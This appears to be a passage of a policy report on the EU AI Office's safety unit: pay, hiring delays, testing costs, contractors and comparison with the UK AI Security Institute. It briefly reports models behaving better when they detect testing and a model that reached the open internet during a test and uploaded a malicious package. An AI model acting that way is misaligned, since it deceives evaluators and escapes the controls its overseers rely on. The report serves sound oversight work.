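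Passing every stage doesn't guarantee an offer. The Commission gave no starting date but estimated that the posts would arise during 2027 if the budget allowed. Parliament and the member states agreed on the EU's overall 2027 budget on 11 November, according to EUbusiness' *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget* (2026). The agreement makes a delay in January less likely, but it doesn't settle how many of the 40 posts the Office will get.

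A specialist who left a permanent job in Zurich for the Office would start on a one-year contract, with nine months of it on probation. These terms may deter her more than the salary.

### What she would earn

A contract agent's starting grade depends on years of experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) gives the usual bands for function group IV: grade 13 for less than five years, grade 14 for five to 17 years, and grade 16 for 17 years or more. With six years of experience, Inês would start in grade 14.

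The basic salary for that grade is €5,034 a month, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025). This scale took effect in July 2025 and applies until the 2026 update. As a foreigner who hasn't been living or working in Belgium, Inês would also get an expatriation allowance of 16%, or €805 for her grade, according to euemployment.eu.

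EU staff pay income tax to the EU instead of to Belgium. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, publishes take-home pay for the same grade in AMLA's *Monthly salaries examples*. Its figure with the expatriation allowance is €4,878, which appears to include Germany's cost-of-living adjustment of 2.7%. Without it, the equivalent in Brussels is

4,878 ÷ 1.027 ≈ €4,750

Pension contributions then rose from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary on 1 July 2026, according to Union Syndicale's *US Flash July 2026* (2026), a staff union's newsletter. That takes another €50 from Inês's pay, though her tax falls slightly. Her monthly pay would look roughly like this:

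| Item | Euros a month |
|---|---|
| Basic salary, grade 14, first step | 5,034 |
| Expatriation allowance | + 805 |
| Pension contribution (14.1%) | − 710 |
| EU income tax | about − 300 |
| Health insurance and other contributions | about − 125 |
| Take-home pay | about 4,700 |

A Belgian with the same experience would take home about €3,900, because the allowance is only for people from abroad. On euemployment.eu's figures, a married colleague from abroad with two children would receive about €1,600 a month more in allowances than Inês. A spouse and children can therefore raise an engineer's income at the Office more than another ten years of experience. The union expects a pay rise of more than 3% at the end of 2026, backdated to July, which would add at least €150 to Inês's basic salary.

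The grading rule is awkward for this profession because large language models are so new that few people have tested them for more than five years. An engineer who had spent four years on dangerous-capability tests at a leading developer would start in grade 13, on €4,449, below a candidate with a longer but less relevant career.

### The same engineer in London or San Francisco

The UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on seniority. About half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical talent. In the same year, Anthropic typically advertised research engineering posts in the United States at around $315,000 to $340,000, before any shares. Converted at the exchange rates of autumn 2025, gross annual pay compares as follows:

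| Post | Gross pay a year |
|---|---|
| AI Office, grade 13 (under 5 years' experience) | €53,000, or €62,000 with expatriation allowance |
| AI Office, grade 14 (5 to 17 years) | €60,000, or €70,000 with the allowance |
| AI Office, grade 16 (17 years or more) | €77,000, or €90,000 with the allowance |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | about €74,000 to €166,000 |
| Anthropic, research engineer | about €267,000 to €288,000, plus shares |

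The comparison is a little unfair to the Office because EU tax is so low. Inês would take home about €56,000 a year, or £49,000. To match that in London, she would need a salary of about £67,000 before tax, which is near the bottom of the institute's range. The two public employers therefore pay junior engineers about the same. The gap grows with seniority and is widest for the people best able to lead a difficult evaluation.

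Neither comes close to what AI developers pay. Anthropic's lowest figure is almost four times Inês's gross pay with the allowance, and Transformer reported that technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven-figure packages.

### Recruitment since 2024

The Commission opened its first two recruitment calls for the Office on 7 March 2024, one for technology specialists and one for administrative assistants, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Specialists had until 27 March to apply. Interviews were to run from late spring to autumn.

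Recruitment from the March calls was still under way on 12 December 2024, more than eight months after that deadline, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). That notice opened two further calls, for lawyers and policy officers.

| Round | Who the Commission wanted | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 2024 | Technology specialists, and assistants in the March round | 27 technology specialists in total |
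| December 2024 | Legal and policy officers | No published total |
| Autumn 2025 | 35 more staff of all kinds by the end of the year | Growth of about 15 by mid-2026 |
| Summer 2026 | About 40 contract staff, including specialists, lawyers and paralegals | Recruitment planned for 2027 |

A few job websites list a call for specialists that closed on 27 March 2026, but this appears to be the 2024 call with the wrong year.

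The 27 specialists are the only clear hiring result, and they make up about a third of the 80 recruits the Commission originally planned. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) reported hopes of filling all 80 posts by the end of 2025. The figure for the autumn 2025 round is a net change based on the total Agence Europe reported, so it may understate hiring if staff also left.

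The Commission hasn't published how many people applied or turned down offers in any hiring round, so it's unclear whether the Office has too few qualified applicants or processes them too slowly. Faster interviews would help if 1,000 qualified people had applied for the first 27 places, but not much if only 40 had.

The first recruitment round, in March 2024, was still unfinished 260 days after its deadline. At the same pace, the Office would still be recruiting from the summer 2026 call around late May 2027, and some of the 40 recruits would arrive only in the second half of that year. The new round could be faster because A3 now has a permanent head and engineers who can interview other engineers.

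### Why does it take so long?

Most published explanations come from people Transformer interviewed in autumn 2025. They mentioned pay, slow procedures, citizenship, pressure to balance nationalities, location and a shortage of European specialists.

The evidence for slow procedures is the strongest, because it includes the Commission's own account of the March 2024 calls. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. This is easy to believe, because an engineer who can test frontier models can find work in less than nine months.

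It is less clear which part of the procedure causes the delay. The CAST test may be one cause, but the posts of A3 head and lead scientific adviser, which don't require it, stayed empty for even longer. Slow decisions inside the Commission may therefore matter at least as much as EPSO's tests.

Uncompetitive pay reduces the number of applicants. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but aren't competitive in AI. In July 2026 the Commission listed 14 member states with too few nationals on its staff, including Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, where skilled people can earn well at home. This also suggests that pay deters applicants, but the list covers the whole Commission, so it is only indirect evidence about AI engineers.

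Low pay can't easily explain why the Commission took so long to deal with its candidates. It also didn't stop Simon Möller, one of A3's first recruits, from leaving Google. Pay probably affects who applies more than how quickly the Commission answers them, except when a preferred candidate turns down an offer and the search has to continue.

The citizenship rule excludes many good candidates, including most Americans, Britons and Indians. The British institute advertises that it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The rule's effect on hiring is hard to measure because people who know they aren't eligible don't apply, but it must be a serious restriction in a field with perhaps a few thousand experienced people worldwide.

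The idea that national quotas delay hiring has much less support. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule exists and thought an unspoken political wish for diversity much more likely. The Office's notices encourage applications from underrepresented countries but reserve no posts for them. A manager might still hesitate to hire a fifth person from the same country, and people outside the Office would not know.

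Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface argued for the last two explanations. She told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that people in it often move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. The moves for higher pay are part of the pay problem already described. A small pool may also matter less to the Office, which is looking for a few dozen people, than to a company that wants to hire 1,000 engineers.

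The British institute recruits similar people and also pays far less than the developers, yet Transformer found that it had hired much faster than the Office. Since both face the same shortage of evaluation specialists, scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the Office's slower hiring. The institute has a more flexible pay scale, recruits from more countries and sits in a city with a large AI industry. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also described the aim as building something like a start-up inside government, free of much of the usual bureaucracy. The comparison can't show how much each of these four advantages contributed.

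On balance, slow procedures best explain the delays, and pay and citizenship rules best explain the shortage of strong candidates. The Office's location in Brussels probably matters less. Inês might refuse to live there, but she might equally like being around so many people who work on policy.

### Leaving, and reasons to come

Only two people are known to have left the Office for the British institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved the other way. If the two who left were among the Office's 27 technology specialists, they made up about 7% of that group. Even a loss of this size could matter, because one person may be a team's only expert on a subject.

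The six-year limit on contract agents' employment causes a larger loss of staff. An engineer who joined in January 2025 must leave by the end of 2030 unless she passes a competition or gets another kind of post. If a unit had 40 contract agents with evenly spread starting dates, it would have to replace six or seven of them every year because of the limit alone.

That affects cases as well as the budget. If the Commission fined a developer in 2028, the company's appeal could easily last into the 2030s. The engineers who designed the decisive test might have left by then, and the Commission's lawyers would have to rely on the records to defend it.

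For two years after leaving, former EU staff must tell their institution about any new job they want to take. The institution can attach conditions or forbid the job if it conflicts with the institution's interests. The rule makes sense for people who have read the developers' confidential safety files, but it may make it harder for an engineer on a short contract to move to the companies most likely to hire her.

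The best argument for working at the Office is its legal power over developers. An engineer there might find a dangerous flaw and see the developer fix it because the law requires it. In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute pointed out on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Office can compel a developer to correct or withdraw a model, which the AI safety institutes in other countries could not do. On the site's recruitment page, it also contrasted the Office with bodies that depend on companies' goodwill for access.

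Both pages were written to persuade people to apply, and in 2024 those powers were still two years away. The summer 2026 call for technology specialists was the first such call open after the powers took effect. A sharp rise in good applicants would suggest that the mission can make up for some of the pay gap.

The work also gives young specialists unusual responsibility. In a unit of about 40, someone with a few years' experience may design the EU's test for a major risk, or question a developer's head of safety about the results. At a large company, the same person might spend a year improving one part of a testing system. The British institute can offer similar responsibility, but its staff can't work on cases that end in binding orders.

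### What the Commission could change

The AI Office can't solve the pay problem as the UK institute did, with an allowance for technical talent. EU staff law lists the allowances that staff may receive, and adding one would require the consent of Parliament and the member states. If they discussed a bonus for 40 engineers, other groups of EU staff would almost certainly ask for one too.

The Commission can hire more quickly on temporary contracts. Under its 2025 notice, a temporary agent normally starts in grade AD 5, but the Commission can offer AD 6 or AD 7 if the labour market for the person's skills justifies it. AD 8 is possible in very exceptional circumstances.

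| Starting grade | Basic salary a month | Compared with Inês's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, grade 14 | €5,034 | |
| Temporary agent, AD 5 | €6,153 | + 22% |
| Temporary agent, AD 7 | €7,876 | + 56% |
| Temporary agent, AD 8 | €8,911 | + 77% |

An AD 7 salary with the expatriation allowance comes to about €110,000 a year before tax. Anthropic would still pay more than twice as much, but the Office could compete with the British institute for fairly senior people. The first contract can also last three years instead of one.

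The main obstacle to hiring temporary agents is finding posts for them. Unlike a contract agent, each temporary agent takes up a post in the EU budget's establishment plan, so DG CONNECT would probably have to take the posts from other teams. Giving priority to officials also adds a step to the procedure. Hiring temporary agents for all 40 posts would be hard, but five or six senior testers at AD 7 or AD 8 might do more for A3 than the same number of additional juniors.

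Faster selection would cost less. The July call already allows the Office to interview people before they take the CAST test, so engineers could assess candidates' technical work first and arrange the test only for those they want. The Commission could also publish a target, such as an offer within 90 days of the deadline, and report how often it meets it. Candidates like Inês could then decide whether to wait. EPSO could hold a specialist competition in AI evaluation, which would let the best contract agents become officials before they reach their six-year limit. Because a competition takes time to organise, it would mainly help the Office keep staff.

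Secondments avoid the pay scale because the home employer pays the salary. A national cybersecurity agency could lend A3 a specialist for two years, and a university could lend a machine-learning researcher if the Commission grants an exception. Both people would return home with a better understanding of how the Office works. But the Office depends on other employers to release people they also need, and a government may prefer to send a policy official who can look after its interests.

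Non-EU specialists might be the most valuable recruits of this kind. The standard form allows for other countries, so the Commission could in principle borrow testers from the British institute, which is part of a government department. The two sides would have to agree on who could read the developers' documents. A British tester might also have worked with a developer's model under a voluntary agreement, and the company would object if she then helped build a case against it. It would be safer for her to design test methods and train A3's staff.

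The Commission could hire non-EU citizens as permanent staff without a new law by using its power to waive the citizenship requirement. The reaction to Scott Morton's appointment shows the political risk, and Parliament might object even more strongly to an American engineer with access to European security files. Limiting the waiver to posts for which a search among EU citizens had failed might make it easier to defend politically, but the failed search would add several months to hiring.

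The six-year limit is harder to remove because it follows from the Office's legal form. EU agencies can offer some contract agents permanent contracts, but the AI Office is a Commission department, so its contract staff can't get them. When the Commission reports in 2029 on whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, it will therefore have to consider which design would keep experienced testers. By then, the specialists who joined in late 2024 will have about a year left on their contracts.

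## With what computing power and tools does the Office test models?

To test Heron, an engineer at the AI Office needs access to the model, a set of tasks, software through which Heron can act on a computer, a safe place to run it and enough computing power. Someone then has to read the results. The provider must supply access, but the Office has to find most of the rest.

| What a test takes | Who supplies it |
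|---|---|
| Access to the model | The provider, once the Commission orders it |
| Test tasks and agent software | The Office or its contractors |
| Computing power to run the model | The provider for a closed model, the Office for one whose weights anyone can download |
| Computing power for the target, such as a copy of a company network | The Office or its contractors |
| Secure premises | The Office or its contractors, or the provider if testers work on its site |
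| People to design the test and read the results | The Office, its contractors or members of the Scientific Panel |

### Access to the model

Ordinary customers have black-box access, which means they can send Heron instructions and see its answers. Testers with white-box access can also study the model's weights and its internal activity while it runs. Grey-box access covers everything in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, testers and governments all adopt these terms.

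Testers usually also want a version with fewer safeguards. If Heron refuses to attempt a break-in, they learn that the safeguard works, but not what an attacker could do after getting past it.

A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and its visible reasoning doesn't always show this. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, therefore argues that outside testers need white-box access. With that access, an engineer could try to find Heron's internal signal for "this is a test", weaken it, and see whether Heron starts to misbehave. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but this experiment probably couldn't be done through a chat window.

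Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill often get much less. Some told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. The longest continuous access that one leading developer gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

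The European Commission's implementing regulation bars providers from imposing technical constraints that would materially impede an evaluation, and lets the Commission set a minimum connection speed. These rules apply only after a formal decision. Before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

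### Tasks, software and a sandbox

Good test tasks go out of date quickly. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that models master within months tests that researchers had expected to stay hard for years. A set of break-in tasks that the Office finished in January might therefore be a poor measure of a model released in September. Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data, and Heron might then remember an answer instead of working it out.

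To act as an agent, Heron needs software that passes its commands to a computer and sends back the results. Testers can get such software for free, including Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024. Setting it up well is harder, because a model may fail simply for lack of a suitable tool or enough time.

The test also needs a sandbox that keeps the model off the open internet. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The Commission is now questioning developers about this kind of incident, and it would have caused one itself if the same thing happened during a test by the Office.

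### The cost of one test series

Suppose A3 gives Heron 40 break-in tasks and lets it try each one 25 times, for 1,000 attempts in total. Each attempt takes 100 steps, and each step adds about 2,000 tokens to the record, half written by Heron and half sent back by the computer.

Heron has no memory between steps, so the software has to send it the whole record each time. The record grows from nothing to 200,000 tokens and averages about 100,000. Over 100 steps, Heron reads about 10 million tokens and writes 100,000.

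Prices vary between models and change often. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, one attempt costs

10 × $5 + 0.1 × $25 = $52.50

and the whole series costs $52,500. Almost all of that pays for reading the same text again and again. Developers offer a large discount on repeated text, typically around 90%, which would reduce the bill to about $9,000. The Office would pay twice as much if it ran the series both with and without safeguards, and five times as much for a model at five times the price.

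The provider may have to bear this cost when the Commission orders the test, since the rules on access don't mention payment.

Speed could be a bigger problem than price. If each attempt takes 50 minutes and the provider allows 50 at once, the series takes about 17 hours. If the Office can run only five at once, it takes a week, and rerunning the series after an engineer finds a mistake in the setup takes another. The minimum speed in the Commission's decision therefore matters a great deal.

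### Running a model in-house

Because anyone can download an open-weight model, the Office can test one without the provider's cooperation and without the developer seeing the questions. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and, The Next Web reported, was billed as the largest open-weight model in the world.

At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone need three servers. A fourth would leave comfortable room for the records of many attempts at once. If the Office rented those 32 chips at €3 an hour each, an assumed but realistic price, it would pay about

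32 × €3 × 24 × 30 ≈ €69,000 a month

Even at a combined 1,000 tokens a second, the four servers could generate the 100 million tokens for the 1,000 attempts in 28 hours. A more heavily compressed version of K3 might fit on two servers.

Retraining a model needs far more hardware. Testers may want to do it to learn how easily a criminal could remove the model's safeguards. Standard methods adjust every parameter and need roughly 16 bytes of memory for each, or about 40 servers for K3. Lighter methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and need much less, so A3 would probably start with those.

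Because Heron is a closed model, the Commission would have to ask for its weights and then protect a file worth perhaps billions of euros. In most cases it would be wiser to test Heron on the provider's computers, with the filters and logging turned off. The Decoder reported that journalists had asked the Commission how it would keep the wrong people from getting access to models, and that the question remained open.

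### Money, hardware or staff?

In this example, staff cost more than tokens. If a specialist needs a week to build and check each task, the 40 tasks take 40 weeks. Reading 1,000 logs at half an hour each takes another 12 or 13 weeks. The total, about 1.2 years of work, costs around €120,000 at the Commission's estimate for external staff.

Staff are the tightest limit on tests of this size, and hardware is the loosest. One series like this would occupy one of A3's cyber testers, of whom there may be only about eight, for more than a year. The Commission can rent 32 chips within days, but its first recruitment round took more than eight months. A3 can save some staff time by using software for part of the reading and by reusing its tasks until they become too easy for the models.

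Money becomes the tightest limit when tasks get much longer. If Heron worked for days and took 10,000 steps per attempt, and the software trimmed the record to the same average length, the series would cost 100 times as much, between about $900,000 and $5 million. Researchers told Axios that cyber tests are already becoming too expensive as they use more computing power. The Office could make fewer attempts, but its results would be easier to challenge in court.

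### The €9 million tender

The Office decided early on to buy a large part of its testing capacity. In spring 2025 it announced a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, by the procurement adviser SamuelK (2025), lists the budget for each of the six lots. These figures predate the bidding, so the final contracts may be worth less.

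| Lot | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Not known |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not known |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

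The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for the contractors on the first five lots. They hold workshops with the Office to map how a harm could come about and how capable a model would have to be to cause it. They then develop tests that only the Commission may see, add suitable public tests, and write a standard procedure and report template. The Office can also order more complex work, such as an uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Regular briefings cover new models, incidents and testing methods.

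This could resolve the question about biological risks that Heron's quiz on laboratory protocols left open. Workshop participants might conclude that novices mostly fail because they can't tell why an experiment went wrong. The contractors would then write tasks about failed experiments, have biologists attempt them, and set a score above which Heron would need stronger safeguards.

The nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that its consortium would work for the Office for three years. Its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones to fill gaps (SecureBio, 2026). It will also compare models' scores with those of human experts and build software to make biological tests consistent.

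The lot on sociotechnical risks covers harms that build up across society, such as discrimination. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark among the group's partners, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work runs from January 2026 until the end of 2028.

The sixth contractor supplies the agent software, a method for running complex tests, and cloud computing support. This lot has the smallest budget, but it may be the most useful for A3's daily work because engineers could run the tests from all five risk areas in one system.

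The whole tender is worth about €3 million a year for three years. That would pay for 30 contract agents, if the Commission could recruit them. Each contractor's share is small. The six organisations sharing the CBRN budget receive an average of about €100,000 a year, enough for roughly one person.

The contractors had only about seven months before the Commission gained its powers in August. The most important tests are deliberately kept secret, so outsiders can't easily judge what the contractors have delivered since. The Commission could publish the number of finished tests in each risk area without revealing what the tests contain.

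### What the Office has of its own

The Office's staff do some of the research themselves. Nine of them wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in 2026, with two colleagues from the Joint Research Centre. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Office organised in April 2025, according to the European Commission. Two of A3's early hires, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, co-wrote it. A3 therefore has people who can design tests and judge other people's, but this doesn't show how many tests the unit can run.

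Much less is public about computing power. The European Commission's profile of the Office doesn't give a number of chips or a computing budget. In a hint of future plans, the Commission's summer 2026 call for contract staff sought specialists in AI chips and the systems that run models, and others who know confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. The Office would need such people to host a sensitive model, but they won't arrive before 2027.

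The EU's public supercomputers have far more capacity than the Office needs for most tests. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and a few dozen of them could hold K3. Access is harder because researchers usually submit jobs to a queue on these machines, but an agent test needs a model that responds immediately and an isolated network beside it. Confidential weights would also need stronger protection than most research projects do. The cloud support in the sixth lot suggests that the Office doesn't expect to run its agent tests mainly on supercomputers.

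The Office may also be able to use the Commission's general cloud contracts. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reported that in April 2026 the Commission awarded €180 million for "sovereign cloud" services from four providers. The services are for all EU institutions and bodies, so the sum doesn't show how much A3 can spend. A choice of cloud companies would still be useful, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, and none of them should host a test of a competitor's model, let alone its own.

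### Help from other public bodies

The Joint Research Centre is the Office's closest partner inside the Commission. It includes the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 to examine how large platforms recommend and rank content. In 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu named this centre in particular as a partner for evaluating GPAI models. The centre's researchers have studied systems owned by large and sometimes reluctant companies. Their help is probably most useful for manipulation and sociotechnical risks, because break-in tests require other skills.

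ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to the most capable models for testing, which A3 isn't publicly known to have used. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, ENISA received Astra within about a week of its release but got Mythos only five months after Anthropic first announced it. Anthropic had agreed in principle in June to give access.

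Euronews (2026) had already reported in early July that ENISA had been given restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model in cyber defence. Euronews may have counted the June agreement as access, or ENISA may have started with a more limited version. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing in September. Testing a version with strong safeguards would reveal much less about how dangerous the model is.

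Anthropic granted ENISA access by agreement and not under a formal order, so The Next Web goes too far in presenting the ENISA tests as an early example of the AI Act at work. ENISA is also mainly interested in protecting European networks. If its testers found that Mythos could break into a hospital's systems, they might concentrate on repairing those systems, whereas A3 would ask whether Anthropic had assessed the risk properly. The same experiment could serve both purposes if the two bodies planned it together and Anthropic's terms allowed ENISA to share the results.

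Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, including in simulated environments, according to ICTbusiness' *EC Presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI*. ENISA and the Commission are also due to publish a blueprint for access to advanced models by the end of 2026, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported. Criteria for independent evaluators should follow by 2027.

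The most ambitious part of the plan is an "EU evaluation capacity", which the European Commission expects to be running in 2027. The Commission will launch a call to set it up, so it will probably be an outside organisation or consortium that supports the Office, not a larger A3. It could employ testers on better terms than EU staff law allows, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

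National institutes can contribute staff and tests. France created INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It links existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, and has no legal personality. But if ANSSI lent A3 a security tester who then worked on an American model, the model's provider might point out that France has its own developer, Mistral.

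The Office also belongs to an international network of public bodies that test AI, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members ran joint tests in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The Office then took part in a third exercise, on AI agents, according to the European Commission. Members combined their technical and language skills, and paid as much attention to testing methods as to results, because small changes in a test's design can change its outcome considerably.

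That lets the Office check its own methods. If Heron breaks in 30 times out of 300 in Brussels and 90 times out of 300 in another country's laboratory, the engineers know that something in the setup affects the result. The languages are useful too, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Estonian. But the network can't take over an enforcement case. The Office is not free to hand a provider's secrets to a foreign government, and other members may not want to help punish a company with which they have a voluntary testing agreement.

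### The risks of contracting out

Contractors supply expertise that A3 may lack, as it may have only a handful of biologists. It would make little sense for the Office to reproduce all of SecureBio's expertise in Brussels. Contractors also give the Office access to non-EU specialists it can't easily employ, since FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American.

There are few qualified testers, however. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's own staff. FAR.AI works on two of the six lots, and SecureBio already had a contract with the US government's testing centre. If urgent cases arose in Washington and Brussels at the same time, the same biologists might have to choose between them.

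Some testers also work with the developers. The Future of Life Institute lists FAR.AI among the outside organisations that tested a leading developer's model before release. FAR.AI's work included attempts to get past the model's biological safeguards. That experience helps it write realistic tests for the Commission. But FAR.AI may hope for more work from the developer, and its staff will know the Commission's secret tasks when they next advise a company. Even an honest tester could reveal something about those tasks by suggesting that the developer examine a certain weakness more closely.

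The Commission can reduce this risk by having someone else run FAR.AI's tests when the model belongs to a FAR.AI client. It must appoint any outsiders who run an evaluation on its behalf as independent experts. Under its implementing regulation, it can choose them from the Scientific Panel, through an open call that may produce a standing list, or through procurement.

The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the provider clearly proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. In Heron's case, A3 could lose its lead tester halfway through 1,000 attempts, so it should have someone on its own staff who could finish the series.

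SaferAI has a different double role, since it is part of the CBRN group and its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, comments publicly on how the Office should enforce the Act. As a contractor, SaferAI may hesitate to criticise the Office, and a provider could argue that an organisation calling for firm enforcement shouldn't design the tests.

Confidential material is harder to protect when more organisations handle it. Even if the Commission checks each organisation's security beforehand, six organisations give a thief more laptops, employees and accounts to target than one would. The Office can limit the damage from a breach by giving each contractor only the material for its own part of a test.

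The contracts also take staff time. If each of the six lots took half of one person's week to supervise, the work would occupy the equivalent of three full-time staff in a unit of about 40. The supervisors need enough technical knowledge to notice when a contractor delivers tasks that are too easy or scores that don't measure the risk.

The Technopolis contract ends in December 2028 and FAR.AI's around the start of 2029. If the tests are no longer adequate for the models by then and only the contractors know how to fix them, the Office will have to pay for much of the work again. It could avoid this by placing an A3 engineer in each contractor's team now, and by having its own staff rerun every test from the written instructions before accepting delivery.

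## How does the Office compare with the developers and with other government testers?

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest match for the AI safety unit (A3), and tests the same models for many of the same dangers. According to its job notice *Director AISI*, the institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical. A3 had about 40 people in total.

The institute doesn't enforce a law, so it needs no equivalent of the legal unit, A2. Its technical staff outnumber A3 by at least 2.5 to one. That ratio probably overstates the difference in testing capacity, because the institute also researches how to make models safer and awards grants to outside scientists.

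Its published staff numbers differ. Transformer put the total at around 250 in August 2025, with about 90 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published about a week before the job notice, reported roughly 100 employees, probably counting only technical staff. The drop from 250 to 200 could reflect departures among policy and support staff, or a different way of counting people on loan. The technical team grew over the same period.

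### Budgets on the same basis

The New York Times also compared the AI Security Institute's £360 million in government backing with about $10 million for its American counterpart. The £360 million must cover several years, because the institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. That is about $88 million, or about nine times the American figure.

The AI Office's spending can only be estimated roughly. Paying the 71 people in A2 and A3 would cost between €7 million and €13 million a year at the Commission's own rates, depending on how many are officials, and the testing contracts add about €3 million. The institute's £66 million (about €75 million) is roughly five to seven times that total. The estimate leaves out the Office's premises and computing, and some of the institute's money goes to other laboratories. Its Alignment Project alone has awarded over £27 million to more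 than 60 teams.

The difference will probably grow. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year.

The institute also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts this with the Office's strategy for obtaining computing power, which it calls unclear.

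### How Britain hired faster

Britain's civil service normally has to recruit through open competition, but the law allows exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 the institute told the civil service hiring regulator that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. The two bodies devised a way to apply the exception to a whole category of jobs.

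Under these "Class Approvals", the institute could appoint a small number of specialists without asking permission each time, if the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. The regulator monitored the results and then let the institute hire more people this way, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The regulator has since extended the method to other organisations.

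Candidates for technical jobs face one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. The AI Office must combine its own interviews with a general multiple-choice test for EU contract staff.

The institute also has more freedom over pay than the Office. *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, lists a base salary of £39,850 at the most junior level, plus an allowance of at least £25,150. The institute says the role is outside the usual pay framework because of the expertise it requires. Without the allowance, a junior tester in London would earn less than one in Brussels.

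The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. However, the usual security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A newly arrived American could test safeguards but might have to wait before working on the most secret material.

Risto Uuk told Transformer that it was hard to understand why the Office was much less ambitious than the institute, given that the Office has a law to implement. The hiring rules explain much of the difference in speed, but the difference in money is a political choice.

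Britain's institute still has some staffing problems. The exceptions are meant to bring in skills for a fixed period, so the institute may also lose experienced testers when their terms end. An interim director was running it in May 2026, and the government was still looking for a permanent one in June.

### Access without legal power

The UK's AI Security Institute can't force a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. When the government was asked in October 2025 whether it would give the institute binding regulatory functions, it answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

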